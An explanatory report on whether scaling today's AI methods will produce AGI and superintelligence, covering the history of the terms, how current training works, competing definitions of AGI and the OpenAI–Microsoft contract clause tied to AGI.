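# AGI and superintelligence: whether scaling current AI methods will produce them

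## What is being disputed?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human performance across nearly all the tasks people care about. The largest AI companies have named one or both as goals, and their systems already do a good deal of skilled work. AI practitioners disagree about whether the methods behind those systems will lead to AGI, and then to superintelligence, if companies keep adding computing power and data. They disagree partly about facts and partly because "AGI", "scaling" and "current methods" each have several meanings, so two researchers who expect much the same future can end up on opposite sides.

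### Where the two terms came from

Superhuman machine intelligence was defined before human-level machine intelligence came to be called AGI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because those activities include designing machines, it could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Vinge (1993) quotes the passage in *Technological Singularity*, along with Good's incorrect forecast that someone would probably build the machine before the twentieth century ended. Good also guessed that the machine would run on vast artificial neural circuitry, which is roughly what the leading systems now do. He thought that designing it would take a better understanding of the brain or of human thought, but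 people who believe that scaling is enough deny that this understanding is necessary.

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud used the term for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can do industrial or military work that would otherwise need a person, from running a mine to planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble the brain, as long as they could replace people in such work. Gubrud also doubted that progress would pause at the human level. A machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably already surpass it, because the machine would need no rest and its owner could copy it without twenty years of schooling.

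AI researchers arrived at the term separately. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls learning of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He preferred the new term to "strong AI" because philosophers already used that one for a thesis about whether machines have minds, and because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insulting name for a chess program as good as Deep Blue. He also had a reservation about "general", because he thought no real system would ever be totally general.

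The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field of interest. Some later definitions are stricter. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg co-wrote, requires superintelligence to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of human experts.

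In everyday use, people have since stopped distinguishing clearly between the two terms. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), places them on two separate scales, generality and level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (LLMs, neural networks that learn to predict text) were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call ASI. This ambiguity matters when a company announces that AGI has arrived or is close, as OpenAI did in September 2026.

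Companies have added to the confusion by changing their stated goals. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in a survey of definitions by the AI-testing organization METR (*AGI*), makes AGI the target and ties it to economically valuable work. In December 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, played down the milestone and predicted a "long continuation from what we call AGI to what we call superintelligence". A month later, TIME reported, Altman wrote that the company was starting to aim past AGI, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Yet OpenAI's anniversary post from December 2025, *Ten years*, is still about "the path toward AGI". In October 2026, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* referred to OpenAI as one of several "superintelligence" developers that the US government was preparing to police.

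In late September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as the name for all AI, however modest. Novaknown's *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (2026) describes this as the name AI's sellers prefer, and cites Axios on a joint effort by Trump and chief executives to "shed AI's toxic branding". Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* objects in its headline that using the label does not make it accurate. Research papers still use "superintelligence" in its older, much more demanding sense.

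### How current methods work

Today's leading systems come out of a sequence of steps, and it helps to know them before asking which ones "scaling" refers to.

Pretraining comes first. Developers take a very large neural network, usually a transformer (a design in which the network can relate each piece of its input to the others), and have it predict text. The network reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. The training program then compares this guess with the token that actually follows. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right token:

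$$\text{error} = -\log_2 p(\text{actual next token})$$

The error is 1 bit if the network gave the right token a probability of 1/2, and 10 bits if the probability was 1/1,024. The program slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to reduce the error, and repeats this across an enormous body of mostly human-made data. It is hard to predict a legal argument well without learning some law, even though no step of the procedure teaches law or arithmetic as such. This is why Agüera y Arcas, in Musser's article, considers next-word prediction a special task that enables a network to do many others.

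A freshly pretrained model continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks. So developers train it further, first on examples of instructions with good responses, then increasingly by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and the training program makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. RL suits tasks with checkable results, such as a math problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass tests. These later stages used to take less compute than general pretraining, but Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year they have started to match and overtake it.

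A model's parameters are fixed when training ends. At test time, meaning while it answers a question, the model can write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or produce many attempts and search among them. Both methods use more computing power per question, and to some degree they improve performance without a bigger network. Each step of reasoning takes more computing power in a bigger network, so Genewein and colleagues think that model sizes may grow more slowly. Developers also connect models to tools. A retrieval system fetches documents and adds them to the model's input, and a code interpreter does exact calculations that the network might get wrong.

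None of this alters the frozen parameters. If a model infers over an afternoon how a company organizes its accounts, it can use that information later only if the information stays in its input or someone saves it as text and feeds it back. A human employee would remember it. Much of the later argument about what current models lack starts from this difference.

### What "scaling current approaches" can mean

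At least three claims go by this name:

1. Pretraining alone. Developers build larger networks, train them on more data with more computing power, and leave the rest as it is. METR's definition of scaling, "training with more compute, data, and parameters", comes close to this, since METR lists algorithmic improvements separately.
2. The whole recipe. Developers do more of everything they do now, including RL, test-time compute and tool use, without a new ingredient.
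3. The recipe plus additions. Developers scale all of that and also fit in incremental improvements that today's models lack, such as a lasting memory or continual learning, the ability to go on learning from experience after training has ended.

The same person can reject the pretraining-only claim and accept the recipe plus additions. A researcher might think that good human-written text is running out, and that a model with frozen parameters will never manage a job it has to learn as it goes. She might also think that someone will add continual learning to today's networks within a few years, without replacing them. She would tell a pollster that scaling won't produce AGI, but also that AGI will grow out of the current line of systems. Both answers reflect the same expectations, so a headline about only one would misrepresent her view.

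Genewein and colleagues write that there is "relatively broad consensus" that the present paradigm, as it stands, is insufficient for human-level AGI. They cite no survey, so this is best taken as the impression of well-placed insiders. They do not conclude that AGI must wait for an unforeseen discovery, because they class most of the missing ingredients as evolutions of the paradigm rather than paradigm shifts. These evolutions include near-unlimited context, working memory, continual learning, and training agents to make robust decisions in interactive settings. They think AGI will need some of these. A paradigm shift would be a more dramatic change, such as a completely new architecture or optimization procedure, a move to analog computing, or pretraining by RL instead of prediction. They expect such shifts mostly as a response to hitting a ceiling, and consider them nearly impossible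 to forecast.

The distinction between evolutions and shifts is useful, but it depends partly on what researchers are doing and not only on how the machines work. The DeepMind report counts something as an evolution if a very large community is already working on it with frontier models. Mamba and S4 are borderline cases. They are sequence architectures whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the computation for a transformer's attention mechanism grows with the square of the length. They could replace attention, which is central to the transformer, yet the report lists them as evolutions. World models, which are internal models of how things behave that let a system predict the results of its actions, appear in both categories. The report counts robust internal world models as an evolution and a move to explicit representations of them as a possible shift.

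Even the standard measure of scale includes some new methods. Forecasters often use effective compute, which multiplies raw computing power by the gains from more efficient algorithms. Most of those gains come from many small changes, so anyone who extrapolates effective compute is assuming that researchers will keep making modest inventions at a steady rate.

The claim that current methods are enough risks becoming unfalsifiable. If continual learning arrives and works, an optimist can count it as a current method and say that current methods were enough all along, while a skeptic can call it the missing piece. The claim is definite only if the speaker says beforehand which additions would count as current methods.

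The same difficulty arises in a RAND study that sorts experts into camps, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). It uses the label "scaling maximalists" for people who expect AGI as soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s from scaling current architectures, with AI itself helping in the research. They allow for incremental improvements in algorithms but consider them incidental next to the effect of more compute, so even this camp is mostly defending current methods plus additions. "Paradigm shift advocates" accept deep learning as a foundation but think it insufficient on its own. Some of them expect targeted innovations to close the gap by the 2030s or 2040s, and they differ from the maximalists mainly in how much they expect innovations to contribute. Others disagree with the maximalists much more sharply, expecting AGI to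 require radical departures and to arrive in the 2050s or later.

### Will the trend continue, and does it lead to AGI?

Sarma and colleagues consider this arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting, and they separate two questions inside it. One is about continuation: will more compute at the frontier go on delivering gains in capability, as it has so far? The other is about sufficiency: will the capabilities that scaling delivers ever amount to general intelligence, or is the trajectory not "pointed at the right destination"? (The study is a synthesis of other people's forecasts and arguments, so it contributes this sorting and no new measurements.)

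Two people may both tell a pollster that scaling will not produce AGI, but for different reasons. One may expect models to keep improving for years at the kinds of thing they already do, but think they will still lack some capacity that AGI requires. The other may think current methods would produce AGI at a large enough scale, but doubt that anyone will reach that scale before money, electricity or data run short. The first would change their mind if a model coped with something truly unfamiliar, and the second if the necessary power stations were built.

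Much of the popular evidence therefore bears on only one of the questions. According to Sarma and colleagues, people on both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so another record does little to settle whether scaling is sufficient. They would look instead at whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more do better on novel problems, causal reasoning and long tasks with many steps. If performance on these stayed brittle despite far more compute, that would strengthen the case that the architecture is at fault. One difficulty is that nobody has yet worked out how to build tests that reliably distinguish real generalization from sophisticated interpolation between training examples.

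Sarma and colleagues distinguish this dispute from the separate question of how fast an AGI would change the economy. The people they call economic skeptics can accept that AGI may come soon and still expect it to transform the economy only in the 2040s or later.

The two questions do not quite capture the possibility that current methods cannot reach AGI by themselves but can produce systems good enough at AI research to find methods that would. Scaling would then lead to AGI indirectly, and even if skeptics are right about what today's architecture lacks, that would not delay AGI by much. Sarma and colleagues describe a strong form of the skeptical position that rules this out. On that view, present architectures fall short of AGI and also cannot invent their own successors, because doing so takes conceptual leaps that current systems cannot reliably make, so human researchers would have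 to make the breakthrough first. A skeptic who expects a long wait needs something like this stronger claim, or a reason to think the breakthrough would come slowly even with AI working on it.

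## How much human work must software do to count as AGI?

Anyone who predicts whether scaling will produce AGI needs a test for when it has arrived. The most common test compares software with paid workers. Gubrud's 1997 definition made this comparison, and OpenAI later built its mission around a similar one. A system could meet the loosest of these similar-sounding definitions and still fall far short of the strictest, yet forecasters sometimes treat them as interchangeable.

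### The wordings

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is still on the company's website, and most later work-based definitions borrow from it or tighten it. Sarma and colleagues use a version in their RAND study that is slightly easier to meet, because a system only has to work "at or above human level" and so can match humans without outperforming them.

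METR sets a higher bar in its overview of AGI's possible effects, requiring AGI to automate "the vast majority of non-physical work" as well as an expert would, including complicated projects that last for months.

The most detailed wording comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on a regular survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available and meet two criteria:

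- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform the 90th-percentile professional (someone better than about nine in ten colleagues) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that such people perform. The comparison is with human performance in 2025.
- Its inference cost, meaning the cost of running it, is at most five times the cost of equivalent human labor.

A footnote to the same post instead requires "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is stricter than the 90th percentile, and the post does not explain the difference. This report uses the two-part version.

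Two further definitions come from surveys of AI researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report what 2,778 researchers predicted in October 2023. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated the date of "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions excluded work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service.

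"High-level machine intelligence" has also been defined less strictly. Sarma and colleagues use the definition from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which required only that a system handle most professions "at least as well as a typical human". At one point they mistakenly attach this wording to the results of the 2023 survey, where the question was about machines that beat workers at everything. A reader could wrongly conclude that researchers had given a date for AI that matches ordinary workers in most professions.

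### What the definitions leave open

Work-based definitions of AGI differ on which tasks count. OpenAI's charter does not exclude physical work, so economically valuable jobs such as plumbing count. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute do exclude it, so a model without a robot body could meet their definitions. The two differ on desk work within physical jobs. METR's definition includes a nurse's record-keeping because it is non-physical work, but the Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves it out if nursing is a primarily physical occupation. Both of Grace and colleagues' targets cover all work, including surgery and truck driving.

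Sarma and colleagues point out that the charter's definition leaves open both what "most" means and which tasks qualify. "Most" presumably means more than half, but work can be measured in hours or in wages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that computer work accounts for 45% of a country's working hours and 60% of its wages. Software that did all of it would be doing most of the country's work by wages, but less than half by hours.

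A percentage of tasks is also different from a percentage of jobs. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, a system could count as AGI even if it fell short on a tenth of the tasks in every office job, and every one of those jobs might then still need a person. Full automation of labor rules this out because it covers whole occupations.

The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task, by 2047. They gave the same chance of full automation of labor, which covers every occupation, only by 2116. The gap of almost seventy years is puzzling because jobs consist of tasks, so one might expect a machine that can do every task to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason. They suggest a framing effect, or that respondents saw the two targets as less closely connected than they look. The surrounding questions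 also differed, because only the people asked about occupations began by estimating dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers.

Definitions vary just as much in which humans they compare AI with. The charter's "humans" could be average workers, trained professionals or people picked at random, most of whom couldn't do specialist work such as tax law. METR's "expert level" excludes the random person but gives no percentile. The strictest comparison is in "top human-expert dominating AI", a definition that Sarma and colleagues credit to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. It requires AI to match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute refers to 2025 performance, which keeps the standard from rising as professionals use better AI. An accountant with a 2030 model will be harder to beat than one working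 in 2025.

Definitions of AGI that otherwise look similar differ in how much the system may cost to run. If a professional charges $200 for a piece of work, the Forecasting Research Institute would accept a system that does it for up to $1,000 in computing. Under Grace and colleagues' definitions, the system must do it for less than $200. The charter and METR set no limit, so a system that needed a million dollars of computing per legal brief could in principle qualify. Few employers would pay five times a worker's wage for the same work unless they badly needed it faster, so a system that met the Forecasting Research Institute's definition could go on sale and replace fairly few people until its price fell.

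The definitions are vaguest about supervision. OpenAI requires "highly autonomous" systems and Grace and colleagues require "unaided" machines, while METR uses the word "automates". The Forecasting Research Institute's two criteria don't require autonomy, and its cost limit covers only running the model, so if an engineer has to spend an hour checking every hour's worth of AI output, the wages for that work don't count. None of these definitions sets a maximum amount of checking. That may not matter much for a short task, but it matters a great deal for a project of several months, because a system that needs correcting every day is doing a different job from one that delivers a finished product.

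Grace and colleagues' definitions also don't require generality, even though people use them as stand-ins for AGI. Because they refer to "machines" in the plural, a thousand specialized machines, each excellent at only one trade, would together count as high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor. The Forecasting Research Institute, by contrast, requires a single system that can work across all the occupations it covers.

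### Possible, in use, or changing the economy

Even with all of this settled, people can mean different events when they give a date for AGI. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages:

1. *Capability.* A system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that developed it. Outsiders may not know, and even the company may struggle to prove it, since controlled tests are better at showing narrow skills than broad competence in real work.
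2. *Deployment.* Companies have built the ability into widely used products or ways of working, but the effects on society as a whole are still small.
3. *Societal transformation.* AI has begun to have measurable, large-scale effects on productivity, labor markets, national security or relations between states.

The gaps between stages can be long. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues don't expect AI to take that long. A company can distribute software over the internet almost at once, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a capable enough AI might help with its own rollout. The distinction between stages also explains how economic skeptics can expect AGI soon but a transformed economy only much later.

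Most work-based definitions describe the first stage. Grace and colleagues explicitly told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption" for both of their targets. In their summary, Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor as requiring "economic deployment", which contradicts the survey's wording. If the respondents followed the instruction, their much later date for full automation of labor can't be a forecast of slow adoption, although some may well have been thinking about adoption anyway.

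The Forecasting Research Institute's definition falls a little past the first stage, because the system has to be on the market. A model that a company kept for its own research would not count as AGI, however capable it was. This rule is reasonable for a survey, where somebody eventually has to judge whether the event has happened, but poor for safety. Sarma and colleagues argue that safety and security measures should respond to capability, because an ability can be dangerous before anyone sells it. They say governments can base labor and education policy on economic effects, which appear later and are easier to observe. They also cite 2024 wargames in which participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

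Some definitions are met only at the third stage. METR mentions one that requires world economic growth of 10% a year, citing an article about Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. By that standard, software could outperform every office worker and still not be AGI if no business had reorganized to use it.

### One invented system

Would a system count as AGI if it did better than the median worker on 85% of computer tasks but better than the 90th-percentile worker on only 60% of them? The numbers in this example are invented, all tasks have equal weight, and "computer tasks" means the same thing as "non-physical tasks".

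By the charter's definition, it depends on what the 85% is a share of. If only computer work counts, the system passes easily, and it passes against the stronger workers too, since 60% is also "most". But the charter covers all economically valuable work. Let $s$ be the share of that work that people do on computers, and suppose the system does no physical work. To outperform the median worker at more than half of everything, it needs

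$$0.85 \times s > 0.5, \quad \text{so} \quad s > 0.59.$$

If the software is compared with the 90th-percentile worker, the condition becomes $0.60 \times s > 0.5$, so $s$ has to exceed 0.83. The same software could therefore count as AGI in an economy made up mostly of consultants but not in one with more farms and factories.

| Definition | Does the invented system meet it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, computer work only | Yes, if it is autonomous enough |
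| OpenAI's charter, all paid work | Only if computer work exceeds 59% of the total (against median workers) or 83% (against the 90th percentile) |
| METR | No, if "expert" means the 90th percentile; possibly, if it means a competent professional and the system can handle months-long projects |
| Forecasting Research Institute | No, at any price: 60% is well short of 90% |
| Grace and colleagues, high-level machine intelligence | No: it loses to the median worker on 15% of computer tasks, and physical tasks count too |
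| Grace and colleagues, full automation of labor | No: it does no physical jobs, and probably few whole office jobs |

The last row's implications for employment depend on how the system's failures are spread across jobs. If it beats the median worker at every task in 85% of office jobs and at none in the rest, it could take over many of those jobs completely. If it instead fails at 15% of the tasks in every job, it may not be able to take over any of them, though each employee would have far less to do.

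Every row describes the same system, so two people could agree on every measurement of it and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

### AGI as a contract term

For about seven years, a lot of money depended on one of these definitions. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, collected the later versions of this arrangement in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). According to his summary, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once AGI arrived.

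The 2019 contract became public years later as an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defines AGI almost exactly as the charter does, except that it replaces the charter's "systems" with "a highly autonomous system". A phrase from a mission statement, which left "most" and "humans" vague, thus became the condition for ending a commercial license. OpenAI alone could decide when the condition was met, as Fortune (2025) explains, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early. OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration, and the loose definition would make one hard to dispute.

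A 2023 agreement reportedly replaced the judgment with a profit threshold. The companies did not publish it, but in December 2024 The Information described documents OpenAI had distributed to investors. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so the threshold looked many years away.

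This is absurd as a description of intelligence, because a company could make $100 billion from a narrow product, and a system that could do any job might earn much less if competitors offered the same thing cheaply. It makes more sense as protection for investors, because OpenAI could not end their claims by announcing AGI before it could pay them.

The companies changed the process again on October 28, 2025, when OpenAI was restructuring as a for-profit company. Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI (2025) published the same list of terms. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now verify the declaration. Several things depended on the result:

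- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive place of Azure, its cloud service, as the host for developers' access to OpenAI's models, would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

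Much else no longer depended on a declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including any models that came after AGI, and could pursue AGI itself. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, set well above the scale of the leading systems of the time. Those limits are a fourth way to set the threshold, based on the computing power that goes into a system instead of what the system can do. Sarma and colleagues consider such thresholds easy to administer but crude, since the same amount of computing can produce quite different abilities and companies have a reason to stay just under the limit.

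The panel gave Microsoft some protection against a premature declaration, but The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that the companies had not published a clear definition, the panel's criteria, or the names of its members. The article also noted that both chief executives had dismissed the concept that year. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term", and Nadella had called self-declared AGI milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking". In a joint statement on February 27, 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but they did not give the definition (OpenAI, 2026).

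Two months later, on April 27, OpenAI and Microsoft removed most of what had depended on it. Under the amended terms that OpenAI (2026) announced, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's license to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement never mentions AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, as did Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyzes the company. They are almost certainly right about the payments, but the announcement does not cover Microsoft's rights to research methods, which a panel verdict could also have cut short.

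OpenAI also gave the term less prominence in a new set of company principles that Altman published around the same time. Heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) summed them up as "Less AGI, more power question". The charter and its definition of AGI remained in place. By the time OpenAI made its announcement about AGI in September 2026, its revenue payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether anyone agreed with the announcement.

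### Is "economically valuable" a fair test?

The charter's phrase "economically valuable work" contains an implicit judgment about which work matters. A nanny's work is economically valuable in the ordinary sense because somebody pays for it. When a parent does the same work for the same child, it isn't counted because nobody pays. The same is true of caring for an aging relative, growing one's own food or running a village sports club. Pay also depends on who is buying, so if tasks are weighted by wages, an hour spent on a rich client's taxes counts for several hours spent looking after the sick. A system that outperformed people at "most" work by this measure could be useless for much of what people do all day.

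Critics also object that these definitions leave out physical work. That is a fair criticism of the METR and Forecasting Research Institute definitions, though both state the limit explicitly with the word "non-physical". The charter includes physical work in principle, but a company could meet its definition with software that does none, if computer work made up enough of the total. The problem arises when people later treat "most economically valuable work" as "anything a person can do".

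Using prices is also difficult because AI changes them. If software learns to translate contracts for almost nothing, fees for that kind of translation collapse, and such translation makes up a smaller share of all economically valuable work. The software then counts as doing slightly less of the economy's work at the new prices than at the old ones. Avoiding this would require fixing the list of tasks and their weights at some date. The Forecasting Research Institute fixes human performance at 2025 levels but does not fix the weights.

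Defenders of work-based definitions can reply that work can be measured, while no one can confidently say the same of general intelligence. Employers know roughly what a task costs and how long it takes. A tester can give the same assignment to a model and a professional, then ask another professional to grade the results without knowing which is which. Sarma and colleagues chose their definition partly because it emphasizes measurable performance over goals or economic effects.

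This reply is convincing for single tasks but weaker for the total amount of work that the definitions require. To check the Forecasting Research Institute's first criterion directly, someone would have to test a system against strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, on nearly everything they do. The institute doesn't propose to do that. It asks when more than half of its panelists will agree that AGI exists, so a vote decides. OpenAI and Microsoft had far more reason than any forecaster to find a workable test, and they had good lawyers to draft one. They began with the charter's wording, reportedly moved to a profit figure, then appointed a panel, and finally stopped making the payments depend on AGI.

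Unpaid work can be measured too. Statistical agencies already do this by asking people to keep diaries of how they spend their time, so one could define AGI by hours of all useful activity, paid or not. Unpaid work has no price, which is a good reason for investors and labor economists to set it aside, since they want to know what AI will do to profits and wages, but a much weaker reason for anyone who wants to know whether a machine is generally intelligent.

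## What definitions of AGI are not based on work?

Several researchers have defined general intelligence by the range of tasks a system can handle, by how its mental abilities compare with a person's, or by how quickly it learns something new, rather than by jobs or wages. These definitions differ from each other at least as much as the work-based ones do, and some don't specify when a system becomes an AGI.

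### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, reviewed nine earlier definitions and found that all of them stressed generality to some degree, but some set no standard of performance. Their own framework, from Google DeepMind, rates the two separately. A system's breadth is either narrow or general, where "general" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Its depth depends on how it compares with people:

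| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
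| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None (this would be superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer to adults who already have the skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of literate, fluent people. A Competent AGI would have to reach the median of this group on most cognitive tasks, and could be far better at some. Morris and colleagues think this level best fits many earlier definitions of AGI. Genewein and colleagues later adopted it as their threshold for AGI, and they describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. The definition in OpenAI's charter is placed two levels higher, at Exceptional, which is a strict reading because the charter only requires AGI to outperform "humans".

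A system can reach any of these levels without leaving the laboratory. It doesn't have to be autonomous either. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, so an AGI that people used only as a tool would still be an AGI.

The framework doesn't include a test. Morris and colleagues expect an AGI to pass a very high percentage of the tasks in some future benchmark, though probably not all of them, since individual people's abilities are uneven too. They also write that a tester can deny a system a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and it can't. These two rules could lead to opposite results for the same system. They also leave open whether any tasks, such as learning a new skill, are required, so it is unclear how to rate a system that knows a great deal but learns slowly.

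Another weakness is treating breadth as all or nothing. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality instead. The objection seems right, because a model that is excellent at mathematics and programming but poor at everything else is much broader than a chess program but still not general.

### Ten abilities from human psychology

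Morris and colleagues had left the choice of tasks to others. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from the tests that psychologists give to people. It defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper's 33 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticizing language models.

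Hendrycks and colleagues base their definition of AGI on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed it over more than a century by giving people many different tests and using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups together tests on which the same people tend to do well. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten of these abilities to machines and made each worth 10% of an "AGI score", with 100% counting as AGI.

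Each ability is divided into narrower ones, each with its own points. In mathematics, for example, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus count for 2% each. A person gives a system the tasks and judges whether it can do them. To test memory storage, the tester might ask for an address mentioned earlier in the day. One test of reasoning has the system sort cards by an unstated rule, with only "right" or "wrong" as feedback. The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions because a developer could train a model on the questions.

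| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

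These numbers are more than a year old and don't cover the models of late 2026. Of the 30-point gain, 13 points came from reasoning and mathematics and 10 from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. The score for memory storage stayed at zero, as expected for models whose parameters are frozen after training.

Developers work around that zero by putting whole codebases into a model's input, so that it doesn't need to remember them, or by connecting it to a search engine, so that it doesn't need to recall facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and give no credit for them. They argue that the distinction matters even to an employer who only wants the work done, because long inputs are expensive and fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context.

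*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that the total score, a simple average, lets exceptional performance in one area hide a complete absence of ability in another. Multiplying GPT-5's ten scores and taking the tenth root, instead of averaging them, would give zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. The objection affects partial scores more than the definition itself, since no system can reach 100% with a zero in any area.

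A score of 100% requires mastery of everything in the tests, which many people with college degrees would not have, but it doesn't require professional expertise. Psychologists' fuller list has sixteen broad abilities. Going by the list in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the six left out include specialist knowledge, smell, touch and bodily skill. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately separate AGI from economic value, arguing that the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent. They use the term "replacement AI" for a system that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people.

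*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several kinds of AGI definition, argues that one advantage of using abilities psychologists had already listed is that nobody can quietly drop one, such as memory, because a favored model fails at it. It also points out that a system could cover all ten areas and still not cope with unfamiliar conditions, because the definition doesn't require it to transfer its skills to them.

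### Google DeepMind's 2026 revisions

Morris returned to the subject in January 2026 with Altman and other colleagues. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* proposes a way to measure how uneven a model's abilities are. They treat generality as the minimum level of a system's abilities, with much higher performance in some areas. For each task, they calculate how many standard deviations the model is above or below the human average, capping extreme values. The "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of those numbers across tasks.

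A worked example uses one mathematics contest and one set of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 above the average in mathematics and 0.47 above it on the puzzles, which gives a lower index of 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to characterize a model, and a low index does not indicate AGI, because a system that was equally bad at everything would score zero.

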